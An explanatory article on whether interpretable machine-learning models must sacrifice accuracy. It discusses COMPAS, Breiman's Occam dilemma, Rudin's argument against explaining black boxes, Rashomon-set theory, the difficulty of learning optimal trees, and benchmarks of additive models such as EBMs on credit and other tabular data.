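# Accuracy and interpretability in machine learning, what explanations of deployed models can show, and learning without centralised data

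## What do "accurate", "interpretable" and "explained" mean, and why are they thought to conflict?

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a forecast. Banks use such models to guess who will repay a loan, hospitals to spot patients in danger, and courts to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. In machine learning, a computer finds the rule by searching for one that fits a collection of past cases, called the training data. Each fact the rule uses, such as age, income or number of previous arrests, is called a feature. Facts like these make up tabular data, which are arranged in rows and columns where each column has a meaning of its own, unlike the individual pixels of a photograph.

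The organisation that deploys a model wants good predictions. Users, auditors and the people it is used to assess may want to understand it. People whose records were used to train it have an interest in where those records go, which is one concern behind federated learning, a way of training in which data stay with their holders, who share only model updates. Many practitioners believe that a model people can understand will predict less well than one they cannot. How far this is true depends partly on what "predict well" and "understand" mean, and each has more than one meaning.

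### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. Suppose a model scores six released prisoners for their risk of another arrest. Police later arrest two of them, who had scores of 0.9 and 0.4; the other four had scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a court reads any score above 0.5 as a prediction of arrest, the model is right about four people out of six, or 67%. A model that predicts no arrests at all would be just as accurate.

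The same thing happens with real data. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) analysed records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, was wrong about 17.4% of patients. Predicting that every patient would survive gives an error of only 20.6%, so the model's accuracy of nearly 83% is less impressive than it sounds.

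AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures ranking, as the chance that a model scores a random positive case, here someone whom police arrest again, above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The six prisoners, two positive and four negative, make eight such pairs. The positive case scored 0.9 ranks above all four negatives, and the one scored 0.4 ranks above three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The rule that treats everybody alike gets 0.5, since ties count as half. AUC therefore distinguishes two models that have the same accuracy. But it depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores were halved, the AUC would still be 0.875, although nobody would cross the court's threshold and anyone who read the scores as probabilities would be misled. AUC also gives every pair equal weight, even when some mistakes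 are more serious than others.

Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that neither number gives much assurance that a model will behave acceptably. One of his examples is a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. This was correct in the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have withheld the care that made the prediction true. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability in situations like this one, where the quantity a model optimises does not reflect the real consequences of using it.

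### Two kinds of black box

People call a model a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of calculation, is too complicated to follow even if its owner publishes every number in it. Outsiders can then at least see which features it uses and probe its parts, whereas they may be unable even to submit a test case to a secret model. Secrecy can also lead to complexity. A secret model with few features is easy to reverse-engineer, so its owner has a reason to add more.

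The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score for recidivism risk, the likelihood that an offender will offend again. According to Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, the company Equivant produces the score from public data and a 137-item questionnaire. *Data and Discretion* also describes its use in the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis. After Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, a corrections officer included a COMPAS score in his sentencing report. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys rather than with a machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could easily understand it if the owner published it.

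Its accuracy is modest, at 60 to 70 percent in previous studies, according to Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017), and an accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who committed no further crime, the score wrongly flagged African Americans as high risk nearly twice as often as whites. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, nevertheless think the argument over fairness has distracted from a more basic fault, the lack of transparency. Definitions of fairness are largely incompatible with one another, whereas a court could simply insist on transparency. Secrecy also hides clerical mistakes. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a published comment on their paper, describes the case of a Mr Rodríguez, who was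 denied parole because of such an error. These errors could be common. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, and a score needs 130 of them, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

Keeping COMPAS secret does not appear to have made it more accurate. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward data she reports similar rates of true and false positives, and of true and false negatives, for the two models. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, also found that a linear predictor with two features nearly matched COMPAS, and that COMPAS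 did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

This is good evidence against paying for a secret score. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because COMPAS is not complicated in the way a neural network is, and a model that is right 60 to 70 percent of the time is not hard to match.

### What counts as interpretable

An interpretable model, such as the Florida rule list, is built so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It might be a heat map of the pixels that most affected an image classifier, a set of similar past cases, or a list of each feature's contribution to one prediction, as in the widely used methods LIME and SHAP. Lipton separates the question of how a model works from the question of what else we can learn from it.

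Post-hoc explanation is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. The worry is faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches what the model does. Lipton observes that human explanations are also post-hoc. People may make a decision by one process and explain it by another.

"Follow" needs unpacking as well, and most writers use three terms that Lipton set out:

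- A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time.
- It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

A model can have one of these properties without another. A linear model with a thousand named features may be decomposable, but nobody can hold it all in mind. A formula with three anonymous features is easy to calculate, but the person calculating it doesn't know what the features represent. A weight can also mislead even when it is easy to read. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy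 or weak immunity. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature. A deep enough tree, for example, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Later papers still use these terms differently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that any simulatable model also has the other two. This does not hold under Lipton's definitions, as the formula with anonymous features shows, but it does if simulating a model means reasoning about it and not just doing the arithmetic. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three terms but applies "algorithmic transparency" to the visible calculation from input to output, which is a property of the finished model and not of its training. Rudin doubts that a general definition is possible. She calls a model interpretable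 if its form obeys constraints that suit the field, such as a limit on the number of terms, or a requirement that risk only rise as some feature rises. Anyone who claims that interpretability reduces accuracy therefore has to specify which kind of interpretability they mean.

### Breiman's dilemma and DARPA's chart

Breiman's 2001 paper contains the classic statement of the conflict. He gave decision trees, which sort cases through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability. He had once shown Colorado judges a decision tree about court delays in which one question singled out "District N". Afterwards he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people there were dragging their feet. But Breiman gave trees only a B for prediction.

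Breiman's alternative was the random forest, which grows perhaps a hundred trees, each on a random resample of the training data and with a random choice of features at each question, and then takes a majority vote. Compared with a single tree, the forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can trace a vote of a hundred trees. He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better.

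Breiman thought the choice between accuracy and interpretability was a false one, though this is less well known. He wrote that the goal was accurate information about the world, and that a simple model that predicts badly may give false information. On the hepatitis data, logistic regression ranked features 7 and 11 as the most important, but a model using only those two had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that every patient would survive. The random forest had an error of 12.3% and ranked features 12 and 17 highest. A model using either one alone had an error of 14.3%. Breiman found these two features by scrambling one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the forest's predictions became. He was resolving the dilemma with what is now called a post-hoc explanation of a black box.

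Not everyone accepted that the dilemma existed. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman that additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on his data. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, considers it the norm. Rudin suggests that Breiman thought otherwise because of the simple models he used. These were linear models, in which risk can only rise or fall steadily with age, and trees from his own 1984 algorithm, CART, which chooses questions by rule of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. A CART tree may predict poorly even if a good tree exists, but the computers of the time could not have searched for one.

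In August 2016, fifteen years after Breiman's paper, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a meeting for bidders on a programme on explainable AI. The programme's manager, David Gunning, presented the conflict as a chart, with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). Deep learning was at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees were at the explainable but inaccurate end. Gunning and Aha later printed a version of the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* and wrote of an apparent "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability.

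Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data. Its axes have no units, and she finds it unclear what experiment could have produced it. She asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. In DARPA's defence, the slide was labelled "notional", and the programme aimed to find methods that escaped the supposed trade-off, including interpretable models. As the programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote that its teams had found evidence that explainability can improve performance. The chart illustrates what many researchers believed, but it is not evidence that they were right.

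### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin's argument about high-stakes decisions, such as those on parole, credit or medical treatment, starts from the premise that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. She holds that complicated and simple methods usually perform about equally well on properly prepared tabular data with meaningful features. She suspects this is because many different models predict almost as well as the best one (a large "Rashomon set"), so some of them are likely to be simple. Interpretability may even raise accuracy, because people who can read a model notice and correct faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures of New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but rereading and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

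Rudin's next premise is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. This argument applies only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified for the loan", can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin replies that several such statements are usually true at once, and the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

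Agreement in output is not enough either, since an explanation may match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Here she returns to COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race at all. (The unequal error rates are a separate finding, and do not rest on this inference.)

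Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. A heat map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how it uses it. In Rudin's example, the heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look nearly identical.

A further premise is that a judge often knows things the model does not take into account, but cannot tell how far to adjust an opaque score for them. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Another premise is that an explanation adds a second model to the first, so anyone looking for a fault has to check both.

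Finally, she argues that the market will not correct any of this. Companies profit from opaque models and do not suffer the consequences of individual mistakes, while a simple rule list is hard to sell. She grants that interpretable models take more work, because building them requires experts in the relevant field and finding the best one is often computationally hard. She thinks the extra work is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions.

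The argument depends mainly on its premise about accuracy. Where that premise is false, the other premises still describe real drawbacks of black boxes, but someone has to weigh them against the worse predictions of an interpretable model, which in medicine can mean deaths. Lipton made this point in 2016, warning that a wish to win doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term aim of better care. Rudin's proposal allows for this, since it would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

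## Must a demand for interpretability cost accuracy in theory?

We might expect a demand for interpretability to reduce accuracy because it leaves fewer models to choose from. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study the effects of this restriction in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They assume that, for a given task and audience, somebody can sort the available models into those that are interpretable and those that aren't, without defining interpretability themselves. We can write H for the whole collection and H_I for the interpretable part. For example, H might contain all decision trees, and H_I only those with at most ten leaves (endpoints where the tree makes a prediction).

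### What a smaller choice of models does to error

The risk of a model h, written R(h), is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Every model in H_I is also in H, so the lowest risk in H cannot be higher than the lowest risk in H_I:

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

The best interpretable model can therefore equal the best model overall but never beat it. In practice, though, nobody knows which model is best, because nobody knows the true risks. A learning algorithm sees a limited sample of cases and, in the simplest version, picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on it. That model may owe some of its success to chance. Its risk has two parts:

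risk of the learned model = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the lowest risk in the collection. The estimation error is how much worse the learned model is than that.

A restriction to H_I cannot lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error, because a smaller collection offers fewer chances to fit a coincidence. To see why, let g be the largest gap, for any model in the collection, between its error rate on the sample and its true risk. The learned model's risk is at most g above its sample error. Its sample error is no higher than that of the truly best model, which is at most g above that model's risk. The estimation error is therefore at most 2g, and removing models from the collection cannot increase g. (This lowers the ceiling on the estimation error, though not necessarily the error itself.)

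Suppose the best model in H is wrong on 10% of cases and estimation error adds 6 percentage points, so the learned model is wrong on 16%. The best model in H_I is wrong on 12%, but estimation error adds only 2 points, so the learned model is wrong on 14%. The interpretable model is then the better one to use, even though H contains a more accurate one.

More data would change the result. The standard bound on g shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the estimation errors shrink in the same way, four times as much data would halve them, and both models would err on 13% of cases. With sixteen times as much data, the unrestricted model would err on 11.5% and the interpretable one on 12.5%. As the data grew further, the gap would approach two percentage points, the difference in approximation error.

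The bound on g also depends on how flexible the collection is. One measure of this is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. For VC dimension d and m training cases, the bound is roughly proportional to √(d/m). But if the collection contains a nearly perfect model, the estimation error can shrink much faster, in proportion to d/m. With 10,000 training cases, d = 100 for H and d = 25 for H_I, the slow rate gives 10% for H and 5% for H_I, ignoring constants, which favours the interpretable models. If H contains a nearly perfect model and H_I does not, the rates give 1% for H and 5% for H_I, and the interpretable models do worse on both kinds of error.

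This analysis assumes that every model is either interpretable or not, and that this classification doesn't depend on the training data. It therefore doesn't cover a team that trains a model, inspects it and then decides that it is clear enough. Interpretability can also be a matter of degree. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies trees that predict the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a black box. The tree also determines which cases to pass on, so a person can follow that step too. Passing on more cases makes the combination more accurate but leaves fewer predictions that anyone can follow. A simple method, growing a CART tree and then converting it into such a hybrid, provably comes within a bounded distance of the best possible trade-off between error and the share of cases passed on.

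Requiring interpretability can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. With plenty of data, the effect depends mostly on how much less accurate the best interpretable model is than the best model overall. The theory of Rashomon sets gives a reason to think this difference is often small.

### Why a large Rashomon set should contain simple models

Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set formally. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the average loss of model f on the training data (its error rate, for instance), and f̂ the model with the lowest loss. For a tolerance θ of zero or more,

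Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is three percentage points, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that gets at most 23% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

Now take a complex class and a simpler class inside it. Semenova and colleagues make two assumptions:

- *Closeness*: every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within some small distance δ of it.
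- *Smoothness*: two models that are close together have similar losses.

One way to measure the distance between two models is the share of training cases on which they disagree. Smoothness then holds automatically for error rates, since two models that disagree on 1% of cases differ in error by at most one percentage point.

Suppose that δ is 1%, and take any complex model with an error of at most 22%. Every model within 1% of it has an error of at most 23% and so belongs to the Rashomon set. By the closeness assumption, at least one of these neighbours is simple. Now suppose there are ten such complex models, and any two of them disagree on more than 2% of cases. No model can be within 1% of two of them, so their simple neighbours are ten different models. A set's packing number is the largest number of points that fit into it at a given spacing. A larger Rashomon set tends to have a larger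 packing number, and therefore more simple models that predict well.

This result depends mainly on the closeness assumption. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, then the best one does too, and a simple model with an error of at most 21% exists however small the Rashomon set is. A large set only increases the number of such models.

The size of the Rashomon set matters more if the simple models are scattered at random. Semenova and colleagues give an example in which simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough for a 99% probability that the best of them nearly matches the best complex model. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. They admit that the example is artificial, and good models are far rarer in practice. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*,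 cite measurements in which even large Rashomon sets made up only about 10^−37 percent of the model class. It would take more than 10^39 random draws to have a good chance of hitting such a set. The simple models therefore have to be well placed, which is what the closeness assumption means.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider the assumption reasonable. They point out that decision trees can approximate any function, and that a boosted ensemble, which adds up many small trees, is always equivalent to one deeper tree. But the deeper tree may not be simple. One of the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues list is for replacing a smooth function with N flat pieces, which is roughly what a tree with N leaves does. The bound on the error is proportional to N^(−1/d), where d is now the number of features. With ten features,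 halving the bound takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many pieces.

The assumption can also fail completely. An outcome might depend on whether someone answers yes to an odd number of ten questions, where all combinations of answers are equally common. A decision tree that stops before the tenth question does no better than guessing, and the full tree has 1,024 leaves. But the rule can be stated in one sentence, so whether a simple model exists depends on which forms of model count as simple.

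Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data. One version of the argument depends on the Rashomon set for the whole population, which nobody can compute from a sample. As an indirect test, they suggest comparing very different algorithms on the same dataset. If the algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting (fitting coincidences in the data), as they do on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the Rashomon set may be large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

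### From noisy outcomes to simple models

That leaves the question of why Rashomon sets should be large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute it to randomness in the outcomes. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime, for instance, may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. Their argument has four steps:

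1. *Noise makes the loss more variable.* Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong about 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cases. The variance of an error that occurs with probability p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. *A more variable loss makes the training data a worse guide to new cases.* Models overfit more easily.
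3. *The analyst notices the overfitting and simplifies.* Tests on held-out data show the gap, so the analyst moves to a simpler class of models, which does better on new cases.
4. *The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.* As a class becomes more complex, bad models multiply faster than good ones. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best.

If the ratio is large, the packing argument suggests that even simpler models would do almost as well.

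Semenova and colleagues tested several of these steps. When they added noise to the outcomes in four real datasets, cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on held-out cases, selected shallower CART trees. On 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as trees grew from depth 1 to depth 7. On six datasets, the share of distinct prediction patterns that were near-optimal fell as linear models grew from one feature to four. They also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and found that the number of near-optimal trees of depth 4 rose with noise on average, even though the class of models stayed the same. They proved the fourth step for decision trees, but only under conditions such as a clear majority of correct cases in every leaf of every good tree. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

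A large Rashomon ratio is also limited evidence, because it compares models only with the best one in their own class. A class in which every model is equally bad has a ratio of 1. The analyst compares the simpler class with complex models only in the third step, finding that the simpler class does better on held-out data. That finding depends on the amount of data, as in the example with 14% and 16%.

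Noise reduces the advantage of a better complex model but does not remove it. In the example above, a complex model that captured the underlying rule perfectly would have an error rate of zero before the flips and 20% after them. The simpler model's error rate rises from 10% to 26%, so the gap narrows from ten points to six. With enough data, a learning algorithm could find the complex model, which would be the better choice. The argument from noise is therefore strongest where outcomes are uncertain and data are limited, which is common in medicine and criminal justice but not universal.

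### Nearly deterministic problems

Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability do not conflict now applies only to noisy problems, in which two people with identical features can have different outcomes. In a non-noisy problem, the features determine the answer, as they do when the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a chair. Rudin says that neural networks dominate in images and language, which are non-noisy, but have brought little improvement on many noisy problems. Her claim also requires that simple models can approximate complex ones well enough.

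Rudin and colleagues note that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated rule determines every label exactly. Few models then come close to a perfect score, and possibly none of them is simple. In the same situation, the faster rate of learning can remove the simple class's advantage in estimation error.

Low noise does not always produce a trade-off, however. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has little noise, yet Rudin and colleagues observe that almost any method does well on it. The digits look different enough that many kinds of model can separate them. Noise also depends on which features are available. An outcome that looks random given a person's age and arrest record might be much more predictable from a fuller history, so better data could create a trade-off where there was none.

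### Why imitating a black box is different

A trained black box usually gives the same prediction every time it receives the same input, even when the outcomes it predicts are noisy. Imitating it with a simpler model therefore means learning a deterministic and often complicated rule, which is hard to do with a simple model. Rudin and colleagues conclude that approximating an already chosen model will generally involve a trade-off, even if predicting the real outcomes does not.

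Suppose that a black box and a small tree are each wrong about 28% of borrowers, but give different predictions for 14%, with each model right in half of those cases. A bank would lose no accuracy by using the tree instead of the black box to predict defaults. If it used the tree to explain the black box, the explanation would give a different prediction from the black box's for about one borrower in seven. A larger tree might match the black box more often, but it would be harder to read.

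*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) describes this trade-off using algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of functions. For a given model f, it sets a limit k on the complexity of an explanation and treats the functions within that limit as interpretable. The number of such functions grows exponentially with k, so a low limit leaves few candidates, and the best of them may be a poor match for f. This trade-off is between simplicity and faithfulness to f, so it does not rule out a simple model that differs from f but predicts the outcomes just as well.

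### The cost of finding a simple model

An accurate simple model can exist and still be hard to find. The split into approximation and estimation error assumed that the algorithm finds the model that fits the sample best. If it doesn't, the shortfall, called optimisation error, adds to the risk.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the demand for interpretability itself reduces accuracy. Consider a rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions: "under 21 and previously arrested, or unemployed and previously jailed, or ...". Computer scientists have proved that, if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no fast algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. But any such rule can also be written as a long list of requirements, each satisfied by any one of three conditions, and a computer can learn that version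 quickly. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 40 possible conditions, since each feature can be present or absent, and 40^3 = 64,000 ways to fill a requirement. The learned list may make the same predictions as the short rule but be unreadable. It also needs more data, since the amount known to be needed grows with the cube of the number of features, rather than in proportion to that number as it does for the short rule.

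Decision trees have a similar problem. In *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) consider a function that some small tree reproduces exactly. The learning algorithm may ask for the function's value on any input, just as an analyst can query a trained black box. They prove that finding an accurate tree is NP-hard even if it may be 100 times as large as necessary, or any other fixed multiple. A fast method would therefore also solve a huge range of problems for which no fast method is known. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) gives evidence that, even when a small tree labels the data perfectly, it is intractable to find a small tree that is only mildly correlated with the labels.

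These results concern the worst case, and real datasets are often easier. CART avoids the search by choosing each question with a rule of thumb. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons in which trees grown this way were one to two percentage points less accurate than optimal trees on average, and up to ten points less accurate on some datasets. Some of the accuracy that seems lost to interpretability may therefore be lost because the tree was built with a rule of thumb.

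A full search is slow because the number of candidate trees grows exponentially with depth. With only 20 features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth 4. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that GOSDT, an algorithm that optimises the whole tree, took up to 100 times as long as ordinary tree methods. Hasty choices reduce accuracy mostly near the top of a tree and only a little near the leaves, so the SPLIT algorithm of Babbar and colleagues searches thoroughly at the top and quickly lower down. This makes it more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with almost no loss of accuracy.

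PRAXIS, the algorithm that Heile and colleagues introduced in 2026, looks for the whole Rashomon set of small trees. For each possible question, it quickly estimates how good the rest of the tree could be, and drops the question if the estimated total of errors and leaves exceeds the allowed limit. On a dataset of 5,000 cases and 472 yes-or-no features, it took 35 seconds, compared with nearly 35 hours for an earlier exact method. Where Heile and colleagues could check the answer, it found more than 98% of the near-optimal trees on average. It can still be slow when there are many good trees. One dataset of only 3,140 cases took about 50 minutes and 29 gigabytes of memory.

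PRAXIS also matched the score of the best possible tree on every dataset where an exact algorithm could finish. So an analyst who searches for an accurate tree of this size without success now has good reason to think that none fits the data, and can try another kind of interpretable model.

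## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

When no small tree predicts well, the usual alternative is a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM looks up a score for every feature and adds the scores together, whereas a tree sends each case down a single path of questions. Much of the evidence about how much accuracy interpretable models lose on tabular data comes from comparing GAMs with black-box models.

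### How additive models and sparse trees work

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, a GAM has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome, which is zero when p is 0.5 and negative when p is lower. The intercept b is the starting score, and each f is a function that converts one feature into a score. In logistic regression every f is a straight line, but in a GAM it can curve, so risk might stay flat until age 50 and then climb.

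The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM with a few extra terms that each depend on two features. Suppose an EBM predicts whether a patient will develop heart disease, with an intercept of −2.0. The patient's age adds 0.8, her blood pressure adds 0.5, and the term for the combination of the two subtracts 0.1:

−2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.8

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.31

A doctor can see each curve as a plot and each two-feature term as a heat map, and these plots and the intercept make up the whole model. But the scores add up in log-odds, not probability, so how much the age score changes the probability depends on when we add it. It raises the probability from 0.12 (the intercept alone) to 0.23 if we add it first, and from 0.17 to 0.31 if we add it last. The doctor can truthfully tell the patient that the age curve multiplies her odds by 2.2 (e^0.8), but not that it adds a fixed number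 of percentage points.

An EBM learns its curves by boosting, which builds a model out of many small corrections. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for everyone. It fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors using only one feature, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the model, and moves on to the next feature. After thousands of rounds, each feature's curve is the sum of the trees that used it. The algorithm then finds pairs of features that explain some of what the curves miss, and boosts a few of those pairs in the same way. Ordinary gradient boosting, the method behind the popular programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, can use several features in a single tree, so its trees can't be added up into one curve per feature.

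An optimised sparse decision tree keeps the questions but limits their number. GOSDT, the tree algorithm mentioned above, looks for the tree that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of all cases to be worth including. A tree with seven leaves and an error rate of 28% scores 0.35. If an eighth leaf cut the error only to 27.5%, the score would rise to 0.355, and the algorithm would leave it out. GOSDT avoids examining every tree by calculating the best score that any completion of a partly built tree could reach. If it already has a better tree, it discards the partial one.

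### The pneumonia model

Lipton's asthma example comes from a real project in the 1990s. Researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team chose logistic regression because the network had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

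Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted a GAM with two-feature terms to pneumonia data, and the pattern appeared as a negative score for asthma. Heart disease and chest pain also had negative scores, probably because doctors treat those patients quickly too. A doctor who finds a score like this can change it without changing the rest of the model.

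It took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma to recognise that the pattern in the GAM was misleading. Correcting the score would probably lower the model's accuracy on the hospital's own records, because asthma patients in those records did die less often, so the corrected model would do worse on a benchmark. Deleting the asthma column before training would be riskier, since related features, such as an inhaler prescription, could take over its effect where nobody would think to look for it.

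### The FICO credit data

FICO, the credit-scoring company, released data on loan applicants in 2018 for a competition to explain black boxes. The data have 23 features from people's credit histories, and the task is to predict who will default. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model of these data could be both accurate and interpretable. Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on ten test folds:

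| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The model at the top of the table is interpretable and works by adding up subscores, each of which combines related features. Its lead is not good evidence that it is better than the others, because each model's AUC varied by about 0.02 to 0.03 from fold to fold, more than the difference between any two models if the random forest is left out. The table is better evidence that the black boxes have no advantage here.

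Simpler models also did well. GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with about 72% accuracy. A sparse GAM with 11 features and no two-feature terms took about three seconds to fit, and had an accuracy of 72.3% and an AUC of 0.790. The two accuracies are strikingly close, since a tree works entirely through combinations of features and this GAM uses none.

FICO's data may be unusually favourable to simple models. Rudin and colleagues describe the applicants as a difficult group with a high risk of default, and the outcomes are very noisy, since a model gets more than a quarter of them wrong. In theory, simple models have the best chance of matching complex ones when outcomes are this noisy.

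### Comparisons across many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Their search for good settings for each model took 68,500 runs, and they also examined the plots that the GAMs produced. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This claim is modest, because a strict trade-off would mean that interpretable models are always less accurate, and a few datasets on which a GAM is as accurate as the other models are enough to refute that. GAMs could still be less accurate on the rest.

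Billa, Orlandi and colleagues used many more datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, but compared interpretable methods only with one another. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and seven on 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. Four methods were tested on both kinds of task. They excluded synthetic datasets, many of which come from exact physical equations and would favour methods that search for equations. They also kept the models small, for example by limiting trees to a depth of six.

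The methods ranked clearly in regression. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. IGANN (a GAM that learns its curves with a neural network) and a linear model with added squares and products of features came next. Plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification, EBMs led slightly, naive Bayes did poorly, and the other methods overlapped heavily. Billa and colleagues could predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best in regression, but not in classification.

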